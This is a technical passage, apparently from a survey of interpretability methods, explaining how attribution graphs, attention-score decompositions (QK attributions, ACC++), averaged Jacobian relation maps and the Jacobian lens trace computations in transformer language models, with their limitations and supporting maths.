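Suppose a source feature has activation 2 and affects the target through one head that gives its position an attention weight of 0.3. If $\mathrm{enc}_t^\top W_{OV}\,\mathrm{dec}_s = 5$, ignoring normalisation, the edge weight is $2 \times 0.3 \times 5 = 3$. The graph contains no node or edge that explains why the attention weight is 0.3.

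A feature's total input, before its activation function, is the sum of its incoming edges plus any encoder bias. Ameisen and colleagues use an activation function that passes this total on unchanged above a threshold and outputs zero below it. If a feature with a threshold of 1 has incoming edges of 3, −1 and 0.5, its activation is 2.5. Removing the source of the first edge reduces the total to −0.5 and switches the feature off. Features in the local replacement model can therefore switch on and off when the model's input changes, unlike the constant gates in Golden's map, but the model's attention weights stay fixed.

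The same construction works for other targets and inputs. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* traces the score of a linear probe instead of a token's logit. The probe is a direction in the residual stream associated with a concept. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies attribution graphs to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text.

### How well the graphs predicted interventions

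Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. They then group similar features by hand and test the resulting explanation by changing a group's activations in the original model.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the features for the final 6 left the pathway for the size mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The 9 is the correct tens digit, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6. These results support the separation into pathways more strongly than the account of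 the exact arithmetic.

Some of the agreement in these tests is automatic because Ameisen and colleagues also hold attention weights constant in the original model during the intervention. A direct edge therefore describes a fixed linear effect that the experiment almost has to reproduce. They point out that the real test is whether changes propagate correctly through intermediate features. They often had to reverse or greatly amplify activations to change the output, and they usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. These choices make the case studies better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

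In a broader test on 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence computed from the graph. The influence measure uses the absolute values of the edges and rescales each node's inputs to sum to 1, so the correlation shows how well the graph ranks effects by size, but not whether it gives them the right sign.

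Ameisen and colleagues also made the same perturbations in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but their squared difference was about 40% of the size of the response. The discrepancies grew over further layers, especially in the sizes of the responses. They suspect that the constant normalisation denominators caused the errors in size, as theory predicts. Both models had fixed attention weights in this test, so the results do not measure the error from ignoring changes in attention.

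### Failures other than attention

Transcoders can fail to reconstruct unusual text. When a prompt asked for malware in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error terms. Error terms have no incoming edges, so the graph could not show why the model refused. A graph of active features also omits features whose absence matters, such as a "can't answer" feature that is suppressed by features for a known person.

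Labels can also make features seem more general than they are. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all of them, although many features had labels such as "say 'during'".

Cross-layer transcoders can also make a computation look simpler than it is in the model. In an analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen, a graph built from single-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features at layer 1. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the mechanism if the model amplifies the signal layer by layer.

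It is still uncertain whether transcoders are worth the extra effort compared with neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder performed much better than neurons whose small activations had been removed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used the replacement score, which is roughly the share of influence on the output that a graph traces to input tokens rather than error terms. With 10 to 100 active units, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than a similarly sparse set of neurons, but TopK transcoders, another common type, did not. The neuron graphs used RelP's coefficients to pass attribution through the MLPs.

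### Which token was copied, and why

Holding attention fixed causes a different failure that a perfect transcoder would not prevent. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from the "Sally" features on the earlier name to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the output. The graph identifies the copied token but does not explain why the model attended to it. The explanation involves "Aunt", which appears before the name and again at the end of the prompt. Its effect goes through the query-key path, which the graph omits.

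The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where option B is 1945. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B and to a feature active on the tokens after it. It would look much the same for any question whose answer was B, because the model identifies 1945 as correct through attention. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts of this kind. They report choosing case studies in which attention was not the crux, so the successes in those studies can't be used to estimate how often the method works on ordinary prompts.

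### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this gap by decomposing the attention scores. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of feature vectors:

$$x_i = \sum_s f_s(i)\,v_s + b + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $b$ is a bias and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. With constant denominators, normalisation multiplies each term by a matrix $G_i$ (any learned offset joins the bias). Substituting the sums into the score $s_{ij} = \hat x_i^\top B\,\hat x_j$ and multiplying out gives one term for each pair of a query-side feature $s$ and a key-side feature $t$:

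$$f_s(i)\,f_t(j)\,(G_i v_s)^\top B\,(G_j v_t).$$

Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. Together with similar terms for the biases and errors, they add up exactly to the attention score. If 100 features are active at each position, there are 102 components on each side and 10,404 terms, which Kamath and colleagues sort by size.

If the denominators stay constant, deleting a feature from the key changes the score by exactly the sum of that feature's terms. Unlike a derivative of the attention weights, this decomposition is exact however large the change is. The softmax then converts the new scores into attention weights.

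### Assigning edges to heads

QK attributions are only useful once we know which heads matter for a particular edge. An edge between two distant transcoder features sums over too many paths to attribute to individual heads. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by using residual-stream features at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer and passes through at most one head at a time.

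The part of an edge carried by attention, from source feature $s$ at position $j$ to target feature $t$ at position $i$, is then

$$\sum_h f_s(j)\,f_t(i)\,\big(v_t^\top W_{OV}^h v_s\big)\,a_{ij}^h.$$

Each term in this sum is a head loading, the contribution of head $h$ to the edge. The rest of the edge comes from the MLP and the residual connection. A researcher can pick an edge, find the heads with the largest loadings, and read the QK attributions that explain where those heads attended.

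This choice loses some of the linearity that transcoders provided. Without transcoders to replace the MLPs, Kamath and colleagues use gradients to estimate effects through the MLPs, and the results may be specific to the prompt. They also tried adding features for the attention outputs to transcoder graphs, and replacing attention layers with a trained substitute. In both cases, so much reconstruction error accumulated across layers that error nodes dominated the graph.

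### Interventions on the query-key path

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries the edges from the name to the output. The QK attributions suggest that these heads attend to names, and more specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only in the key inputs of selected heads, so the values could still carry "Sally". The model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names instead, which is good evidence that these features help direct attention.

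An earlier set of heads moves information from "Aunt" to the "Sally" token. Their scores come mainly from query features for first names matching key features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". This resembles the two-step induction mechanism in small attention-only models, but these heads match categories of word as well as particular tokens. Kamath and colleagues did not examine the effect of position, which should matter if a text contains more than one aunt.

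The induction test required changing about 3–10% of the model's heads. When Kamath and colleagues held the attention weights of all the other heads constant, changing fewer than half as many had the same effect. They suspect the cause is self-repair, in which a later head starts attending to the name when an earlier one stops. Fixing the attention weights prevents this, which can make a group of heads appear more important than it is in the ordinary model. The same concern applies to the tests in *Circuit Tracing*.

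Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French prompt "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("the opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". The original attribution graph had edges from features for smallness to features for largeness but did not explain the reversal. Head loadings assign these edges to a limited set of heads. Inhibiting features for "opposite" in these heads' queries made the model predict words close to "petit" in meaning, such as "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but weaker effect. The request for an opposite therefore works at least partly by controlling when these heads attend.

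For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads generally tend to attend to "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context requires choosing between options. Kamath and colleagues tested this by reducing these features at option B and adding them at option A or C, and report that the results supported the mechanism. They could not determine how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

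A yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow shows how much the choice of head can matter. The features leading to the answer receive input from broadly similar features on "banana" whether the question says yellow or red, but one set of heads carries that input when the colour fits the fruit and another when it does not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A fixed-attention graph that summed over heads would show similar inputs leading to opposite answers without explaining why.

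These interventions test the query-key path directly, which the earlier experiments with fixed attention could not do. But they cover only a few prompts, and Kamath and colleagues give no overall success rate.

### Competition between positions

The softmax compares scores across positions, so fully explaining one attention score does not explain the attention weight. Suppose a head can attend to two names. A term that is high for any name adds 5 to both scores, and a more specific match adds 1 to the first score and subtracts 1 from the second. The scores are then 6 and 4, and the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The general name term is the largest part of the first score, but removing it from both scores would leave the weights unchanged. The specific match explains why the head attends more to the first name.

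Kamath and colleagues compute attributions, including negative ones, at every position, so a researcher can make this comparison by hand. They do not yet have an automatic way to find the terms that stop a head from attending elsewhere.

### ACC++

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) takes the competition into account by explaining the attention weight itself. Its method, ACC++, runs on the activations from a single forward pass and needs no transcoders or second prompt. It starts from a head attending from position $i$ to position $j$, and splits the vector at $i$ into a sum of contributions from each earlier head, MLP and token embedding.

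The singular value decomposition of the query-key matrix, $B = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$, provides pairs of directions that the head compares. Each combination of an earlier component $c$ and a direction $k$ is a candidate signal. If $o_c$ is the component's contribution at position $i$, then, leaving normalisation aside, the signal adds

$$C_m = (u_k^\top o_c)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_m)$$

to the score of every available position $m$. The contributions of all the candidates sum to the exact scores.

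ACC++ ranks the candidates using integrated gradients. It scales the scores from zero, where attention is uniform, up to their actual values, and averages each candidate's effect on the chosen weight along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \int_0^1 p_j(t)\Big(C_j - \sum_m p_m(t)\,C_m\Big)\,dt, \qquad p(t) = \mathrm{softmax}(t\,s_i).$$

The bracketed term is the same comparison with the weighted average as in the softmax derivative. In the example with two names, the general preference gets zero because it adds equally to both scores, and the specific match gets the full increase from 0.5 to 0.88. Averaging the derivative along the path also helps when attention is saturated. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the derivative with respect to the score gap is only 0.01, but the average is about 0.11.

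The method then removes the highest-ranked signals one by one, recomputing the softmax each time, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. For the indirect object task, this threshold was $2.5/n$ with $n$ available positions, or 0.17 for 15 positions. The method repeats the procedure for the keys, then applies it to the earlier heads it has found. Franco and colleagues compared the resulting circuits with those from ACC, their earlier method, which approximated the softmax with a linear function. These are their average circuit sizes on the indirect object task:

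| Model | Nodes: ACC | Nodes: ACC++ | Edges: ACC | Edges: ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia 160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Most of the signals use a single direction. Removing the signals substantially affected the models' performance on the task, while removing random signals had much weaker effects. Although smaller, the circuits overlapped with those from patching methods about as well as ACC's did. The removal criterion shows that a head would largely stop attending without the selected signals, not that those signals alone would be enough to make it attend.

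Franco and colleagues used a language model to describe each signal in words, then tested whether the description fitted strongly activating texts better than random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia 160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The test is lenient, since a description only has to do reliably better than chance, but most signals in Gemma 2 2B, the largest model, still failed it.

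The circuits show that in GPT-2 Small, head 9 in layer 9 copies the recipient's name whether that name comes first or second in the sentence, but finds it in different ways. When the name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the head uses a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A map of copied content with attention fixed would miss this difference, because the head applies the same value-output matrix in both cases. Pythia 160M's circuits varied more with the wording of the prompt than with the order of the names, so the pattern in GPT-2 Small is not universal.

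In a multilingual version of the task, circuits in mGPT grouped first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, but this comparison included only six language pairs.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* offers another way to explain attention, using differences between covariance matrices to find low-dimensional subspaces in which queries and keys match. It identifies subspaces for semantic categories and for binding (which items in a text belong together).

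When an MLP writes the signal that attracts a head's attention, ACC++ identifies the MLP but does not trace what caused it to write that signal. Attribution graphs are most useful at this step, since with transcoders they can trace the MLP's inputs, but they take the attention weights as given.

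## Tests on new inputs: averaging linear maps over examples

A linear map computed on one prompt describes the model on that prompt, and the circuits that Franco and colleagues traced changed with the order of the names or the wording of the prompt. To describe a class of inputs, researchers compute a map for each of several examples and average the maps. They can then test the average on new inputs.

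### What averaging does to the two maps

Each map is exact at its own reference input, but the average usually isn't exact at any of them. For example, the two-token head from the theoretical analysis attends mainly to the larger token, so its attention weights are $(0.1192,\ 0.8808)$ at the reference input $(1, 2)$ and $(0.8808,\ 0.1192)$ at $(3, 2)$. Averaging over these two inputs gives a fixed-attention map of $(0.5,\ 0.5)$, which weights both tokens equally whichever is larger, and a Jacobian of $(0.5,\ 0.605)$. The table shows the predictions for $x_2 = 2$.

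| $x_1$ | True output | Averaged fixed attention | Averaged Jacobian, averaged offset | Averaged Jacobian, refitted offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference) | 1.88 | 1.50 | 1.29 | 1.88 |
| 2 (new) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.79 | 2.38 |
| 3 (reference) | 2.88 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.88 |

Averaging the two Taylor offsets makes the Jacobian's predictions too low by 0.59 at both reference inputs. Each offset is $F(x_i) - J_i x_i$, and the average of $J_i x_i$ differs from the average Jacobian times the average input whenever the Jacobian varies with the input. The last column instead shows predictions using the offset that gives the correct average output. This offset happens to make the predictions exact at both reference inputs, but it increases the error at the new one.

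Averaging can also bring the two families closer together. At $(1, 2)$ the query-key path contributes $-0.21$ to the slope for $x_1$, and at $(3, 2)$ it contributes $+0.21$. Raising $x_1$ always shifts attention toward position 1, which lowers the output if that position holds the smaller token and raises it if it holds the larger one. The two contributions cancel, so both averaged maps have a slope of 0.5 for $x_1$. The cancellation is exact only because these inputs are symmetric, and the query-key path still adds 0.105 to the averaged slope for $x_2$. A head's value path cannot cancel in this way because, leaving normalisation aside, it is a positive multiple of the same matrix $W_{OV}$ for every text.

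### Relation maps

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, averaged Jacobians over facts that share a relation. In the fact that Miles Davis plays the trumpet, for example, the subject is Miles Davis, the relation is "plays the instrument" and the object is "trumpet". Let $s$ be the residual-stream vector at the subject's last token in some middle layer, and let $F(s, c)$ be the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the object, given the rest of the prompt $c$. From $n$ examples they computed

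$$W = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\Big|_{(s_i, c_i)}, \qquad b = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(F(s_i,c_i) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\Big|_{(s_i,c_i)} s_i\Big),$$

and predicted the final vector for a new subject as

$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b.$$

Here $\beta$ is a correction factor, and LRE stands for linear relational embedding, although the map is affine. They computed full Jacobians, without detaching any part of the computation. For each relation, they used eight examples and placed the other seven before each one so that the model would recognise the relation.

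Their main measure was faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map's most likely next token matches the model's. They tested 47 relations, mainly on GPT-J, a 2021 model. For 48% of the relations, they found maps that worked for a majority of subjects. The table shows results for four relations, each with one prompt wording. The last column comes from an editing test described below.

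| Relation | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to its superlative | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Country to its capital | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Athlete to their sport | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Person to their occupation | 0.41 | 0.55 |

The test included only facts that GPT-J predicted correctly, so the failures do not simply reflect missing knowledge. GPT-J correctly predicted the chief executives of 69 companies, for example, but no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness on that relation. The relations with the lowest faithfulness tended to have people or companies as their objects. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the sets of possible people and companies may be too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer. They scored only the first token of each object, which makes the test easier for objects that span several tokens.

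The averaged Jacobian was more faithful than a linear regression fitted to the same number of examples. The regression's eight pairs of vectors contain no information about directions in which the eight subjects do not differ, while each Jacobian describes the response to a small change in any direction. The averaged Jacobian was also more faithful than two simpler maps, one that leaves $s$ unchanged and one that adds the same vector to every $s$. An averaged Jacobian computed from the subject's input embedding did worse too, so the early layers evidently do some necessary processing before the relation becomes linear.

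In the editing test, Hernandez and colleagues inverted the map to find a change in the subject's vector that should produce a different object. For a target vector $o'$ taken from another subject, the change is

$$\Delta s = W^\dagger(o' - o),$$

where $W^\dagger$ is a low-rank approximate inverse, since a full inverse would amplify noise from the small singular values. After such an edit, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar". Averaged over relations, the edits succeeded 81% of the time, compared with a faithfulness of 59%. An edit needs only to push the vector far enough in a suitable direction, so it can succeed even if the map is wrong about the size of the effect. They also chose the layer and rank for each relation to maximise the success of edits, which favours this measure.

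The maps could also recover facts from prompts designed to mislead the model. Hernandez and colleagues stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked GPT-J to complete the sentence. The true answer was its top prediction in only 2% of 11,891 such prompts. Applying the relation map to the subject's vector at its last mention gave the true answer in 54%. This is good evidence that the vector still held the fact, but it also means that the map did not predict what the model would say on these prompts.

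### Why the averaged slope is too small

Without the correction ($\beta = 1$), average faithfulness in GPT-J was 43%. It rose to 59% with $\beta = 2.25$, the value used in the paper. With $\beta = 0$, only the offset remains, so the map gives the same answer for every subject, and average faithfulness was 17%.

Hernandez and colleagues moved in a straight line from one subject's vector to another's and compared the actual change in the output with the change that $W$ predicted. The actual change was 2.5 to 4.3 times larger for the four relations they list. They suggest that layer normalisation, which discards the scale of its input, is the cause.

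Another possible reason is that the model responds most steeply between the examples, where the average includes no Jacobians. For example, $\tanh(x)$ has a slope of only 0.071 at $x = -2$ and $x = 2$, but it rises from $-0.964$ to $0.964$ between them, an average slope of 0.482. The average of the two derivatives is therefore smaller than the average slope by a factor of 6.8.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, observed a response of this shape in Anthropic's Claude models. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country's value to the other's. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed near one value and then switched sharply to the other. This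 shows that a transformer can respond weakly to input changes near a real name's embedding and strongly to changes between two such embeddings. It does not establish the cause of Hernandez and colleagues' result, because they mixed vectors in the middle of a different model.

The factor $\beta$ is a crude correction because it multiplies all of $Ws$, including the part that is the same for every subject. With $\beta = 2.25$, the map would miss the training outputs even if $F$ were perfectly linear. Using $W\bar s + b + \beta W(s - \bar s)$ instead, where $\bar s$ is the average subject, would scale only the response to differences from that average.

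### Averaged fixed-attention maps on the same task

Atad and colleagues tested their fixed-attention map on the relation task, using Pythia-1B. They averaged the full affine maps from three examples of a relation, applied the average to new prompts, and counted how often its top token matched the model's. They report higher accuracy than Hernandez and colleagues' method on most relations. On some relations, such as the typical age of people in an occupation, both methods' accuracy was close to chance.

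This is the most direct comparison of the two families on new inputs, but the conditions differed in ways that favour the fixed-attention map:

- Atad and colleagues computed the averaged Jacobians from the input embeddings, so that both methods started from the same layer. Hernandez and colleagues had already found that their method works much worse there than in the middle layers.
- The fixed-attention map acts on every token of the prompt. The original relation method reads only the last token of the subject, and at the embedding layer that vector contains nothing about the earlier tokens of a longer name.
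- The fixed-attention map has a separate matrix for each position, so Atad and colleagues kept only prompts of the most common length for each relation. The subject then occupies the same positions each time, and a head that attends to it in the training prompts will probably do so in the new ones.
- They kept only test prompts on which the correct object was among Pythia's top 20 predictions.

They tuned $\beta$ for the baseline, choosing 2.5 after trying several values. But the two methods also treat normalisation and the MLPs differently, so even with matched setups, comparing them would not isolate the effect of holding the attention weights constant. Isolating that effect would require averaging the ordinary Jacobian, with its offset, over all the same positions.

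The result still shows that an average of three fixed-attention maps can generalise, at least within a fixed sentence pattern. One would expect averaging to work best in this case, because the heads can keep attending to the same positions when only the subject changes. The values they move do change, but the value path includes that change.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, extends the average from one relation to text in general. Gurnee and colleagues compute one matrix per layer,

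$$J_\ell = \Big\langle \frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \Big\rangle_{t' \ge t},$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $z_{t'}$ is the final-layer vector at position $t'$, and the angle brackets denote an average. The average covers every source position, every later position including the source itself, and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text resembling the training data. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's final normalisation and unembedding:

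$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, N(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The result is a ranked list of the tokens that the activation tends, on average, to make the model produce now or later. Each token also has a direction in the residual stream, its row of $W_U J_\ell$, which they call its J-lens vector. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main model, they used the output of the second-to-last layer as the target, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

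They compared the J-lens with two older methods that read intermediate activations as tokens:

| Lens | Map from layer $\ell$ to the final layer | How researchers obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | the identity | no fitting |
| Tuned lens | an affine map | training it to match the model's next-token predictions |
| J-lens | $J_\ell$ | averaging derivatives |

The logit lens assumes that the middle layers represent concepts along the same directions as the final layer. The tuned lens learns a map from each middle layer to the final layer, including an offset. The J-lens measures how strongly the activation points in directions that promote each token. It omits the Taylor offset, so $J_\ell h_\ell$ is not a first-order prediction of the final vector.

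### Recovering intermediate steps

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six kinds of prompt. For each, they knew an intermediate concept that the model should compute but that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. One prompt asks for a colour and requires the model to identify the planet Mars first. Here the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at later layers. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but its readings were unintelligible in the first 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from the 38% point onward and never ranked "Mars" first.

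For each set, they measured how often the intermediate concept appeared among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, for a range of $k$. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its advantage over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and word association, and large for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhyming poetry and misspelled words. The tuned lens did worst overall, and its top tokens almost never included the concept on the association and poetry prompts. In those cases the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to predict the next token would be unlikely to rank the concept highly.

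The J-lens can also show several steps of a computation in order. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the J-lens showed 21 first, then 42 about 8% deeper into the model, and finally 49. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this order with activation patching, which they report affected the computation at the same depths.

The J-lens does worst at predicting the next token. Through most of the network, its predictions were further from the model's than those of the logit lens, which uses no information about the later layers. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a lens that predicts the answer early may hide the steps that lead to it. Their view is reasonable for a tool meant to find intermediate concepts, but the result also means that multiplying by $J_\ell$ is a poor substitute for running the remaining layers on new text.

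The tuned lens can predict better than the logit lens without extracting more information from the activation. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, its matrix was effectively the identity, and nearly all its advantage over the logit lens came from the learned offset. The offset is the same for every input, so the lens was mostly predicting common tokens.

### Ablation and swap tests

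A concept might appear in a lens without affecting the answer. Gurnee and colleagues therefore removed the activation's component along each lens's vector for the intermediate concept. On the two-step questions, removing the J-lens component changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens component.

They also swapped one concept for another. For the vectors $v_s$ and $v_t$ of two tokens, let $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ and let $c = V^\dagger h$ be the activation's two coordinates along them. The swap is

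$$h \leftarrow h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the coordinates. The rest of the activation stays the same. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens and tuned-lens vectors worked less often in all three models.

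The "ant" vector might already contain some of the answer "6". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the vectors for the answers and compared the layers at which the two swaps took effect. The concept swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that later layers still had to compute the answer.

In a further experiment, J-lens vectors, which come from the averaged Jacobian, affected the model's answers far more than their share of the variance would suggest. Gurnee and colleagues estimated a direction for each intermediate concept without using derivatives, by averaging activations over prompts that imply it. They then approximated this direction with a combination of up to 25 J-lens vectors, which typically accounted for only 10–15% of its variance. Swapping that part gave the expected answer on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the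 remainder did so on 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, the success rate fell to 6%.

These tests are evidence that the linear prediction has the right direction, but not that it has the right size. Swaps are large changes, and a swap counted as a success whenever the right token ranked first. Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether $J_\ell\delta$ matches the actual change in the final vector for a given $\delta$.

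### Blocking gradients through queries and keys

Gurnee and colleagues also computed a version of the J-lens with the attention weights held fixed. They set the gradients through the query and key projections to zero, so a change in an activation could affect later positions only through the values. The normalisation denominators and MLP activations were not held fixed, so this test isolates the query-key path better than the TensorLens comparison does.

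They compared this version with four other ways of computing the gradients in Sonnet 4.5, which varied the target layer and whether to include effects on the current position, later ones, or both. For each, they tried both the mean and the median over prompts. All the versions recovered intermediate concepts about equally well, though the mean taken at the second-to-last layer did slightly better. In the ablation test, blocking the query and key gradients sometimes increased the effect of removing a concept's direction.

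The ablations behind this increase ran on the real model, where attention was free to change, so directions computed without the query-key path could have a larger total effect than directions computed with it. Gurnee and colleagues do not explain why. One possible reason is cancellation, as in the two-token example. The sign of the query-key term depends on what the other positions contain, so such terms may add more noise than signal when averaged over many texts. Gurnee and colleagues do report that the Jacobians of individual samples are sometimes heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large ones can distort an average.

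Despite this result, the query-key path can still matter on a particular prompt. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the model found the right name by matching queries with keys, and a fixed-attention graph missed that step. An average over unrelated texts would probably miss it too, whether or not the gradients through queries and keys were blocked.

### Stein's lemma and least-squares fits

The tuned lens and the J-lens both replace the later layers with one map per layer, but one comes from fitting outputs and the other from averaging derivatives. Stein's lemma gives a condition under which the two approaches agree. If $x$ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and $g$ is differentiable and does not grow too fast, then

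$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)(x-\mu)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear fit to $g$ in the least-squares sense. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, apply this to the J-lens. They treat the average of the present and future final-layer vectors as a function $f$ of the activation $h$, so that for Gaussian activations

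$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1} = W^*,$$

where $W^*$ is the least-squares matrix.

The proof uses integration by parts. If $p$ is the density of $h$, then the average derivative is $\int \nabla f\, p = -\int f\,\nabla p$, provided that $f\,p$ vanishes far from the origin. For a Gaussian, $\nabla p = -\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)\,p$, and substituting this gives the result. For any other distribution, $\nabla \log p$ contains an additional term $r(h)$, and the two matrices differ by

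$$W^* - \mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h) - \mathbb{E}f)\, r(h)^\top\big].$$

In the $\tanh$ example, the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both 0.365 for Gaussian inputs with a standard deviation of 2. For inputs that are always $-2$ or $2$, with the same mean and variance, the average derivative is 0.071 and the least-squares slope is 0.482. Activations for a limited set of names may form clusters rather than a smooth distribution, and averaged Jacobians could then underestimate the slope, as they did in the relation experiments.

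The lemma also assumes that the output depends on $h$ alone, but a transformer's output depends on other positions too. Suppose the final value is $h + 2c$, where $c$ comes from the rest of the context and tends to equal $0.5h$. The derivative with respect to $h$ is 1, because changing $h$ inside the network does not change $c$. The least-squares slope is 2, because $h$ also helps to predict $c$. The two differ even if everything is linear and Gaussian. This fits the behaviour of the tuned lens, which can predict an answer from an early activation before the model has computed that answer from other information. Gurnee and colleagues describe its training objective as correlational rather than causal.

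They put the lemma to practical use in a "template lens" for words that span several tokens, which the J-lens cannot represent. For each of about 12,700 words $w$, they average the activations $\mu_w$ at the end of passages that lead up to it, and compute

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant for numerical stability. If $g$ is the probability that the next word is $w$, the right-hand side of Stein's lemma equals that word's overall probability times $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$, which has nearly the same direction. The template lens uses no derivatives, but it performed about as well as the J-lens on single-token concepts, both for reading and for swapping. It kept working for longer words, where the J-lens often failed. It also sometimes gave the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does. The theoretical connection is therefore a useful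 guide in the middle layers despite its unrealistic assumptions.

### Why the early layers fail

The J-lens gives mostly noise in about the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Yan and colleagues propose two sources of error. The remaining layers may be too nonlinear for any single matrix to describe, and the activations may be far enough from Gaussian that the averaged Jacobian is not the best matrix. They estimated both errors at each layer of Qwen3-8B and found that both shrank towards the output. This is plausible because earlier activations pass through more nonlinear layers.

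Their formula for the total error is not quite right, because it adds the squared difference between the two matrices to a squared error in the output, which is a different kind of quantity. The non-Gaussian term contributes $\mathrm{tr}(E\,\Sigma\,E^\top)$ to the output error, where $E = W^* - \mathbb{E}[J_f]$. This weights the difference between the matrices by how much the activations vary in each direction. Correcting the formula could change the relative importance of the two sources of error, but it would not affect their finding that the error of the best linear fit shrinks with depth.

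Gurnee and colleagues consider another explanation, that the early layers have not yet formed concepts the model could express as words. They acknowledge that the J-lens alone cannot distinguish this from a failure of the method. Their experiment with mixed country names offers some independent evidence for this explanation. They measured the sharp switch between countries without using the lens, and it began at about the depth where J-lens readings became meaningful. The tuned lens's early matrix was close to the identity, which also suggests that a better-fitted linear map would not recover much more about the next token. Both explanations could be true. Yan and colleagues tested theirs on only one model, in work they describe as still in progress.

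### What the average keeps and what it removes

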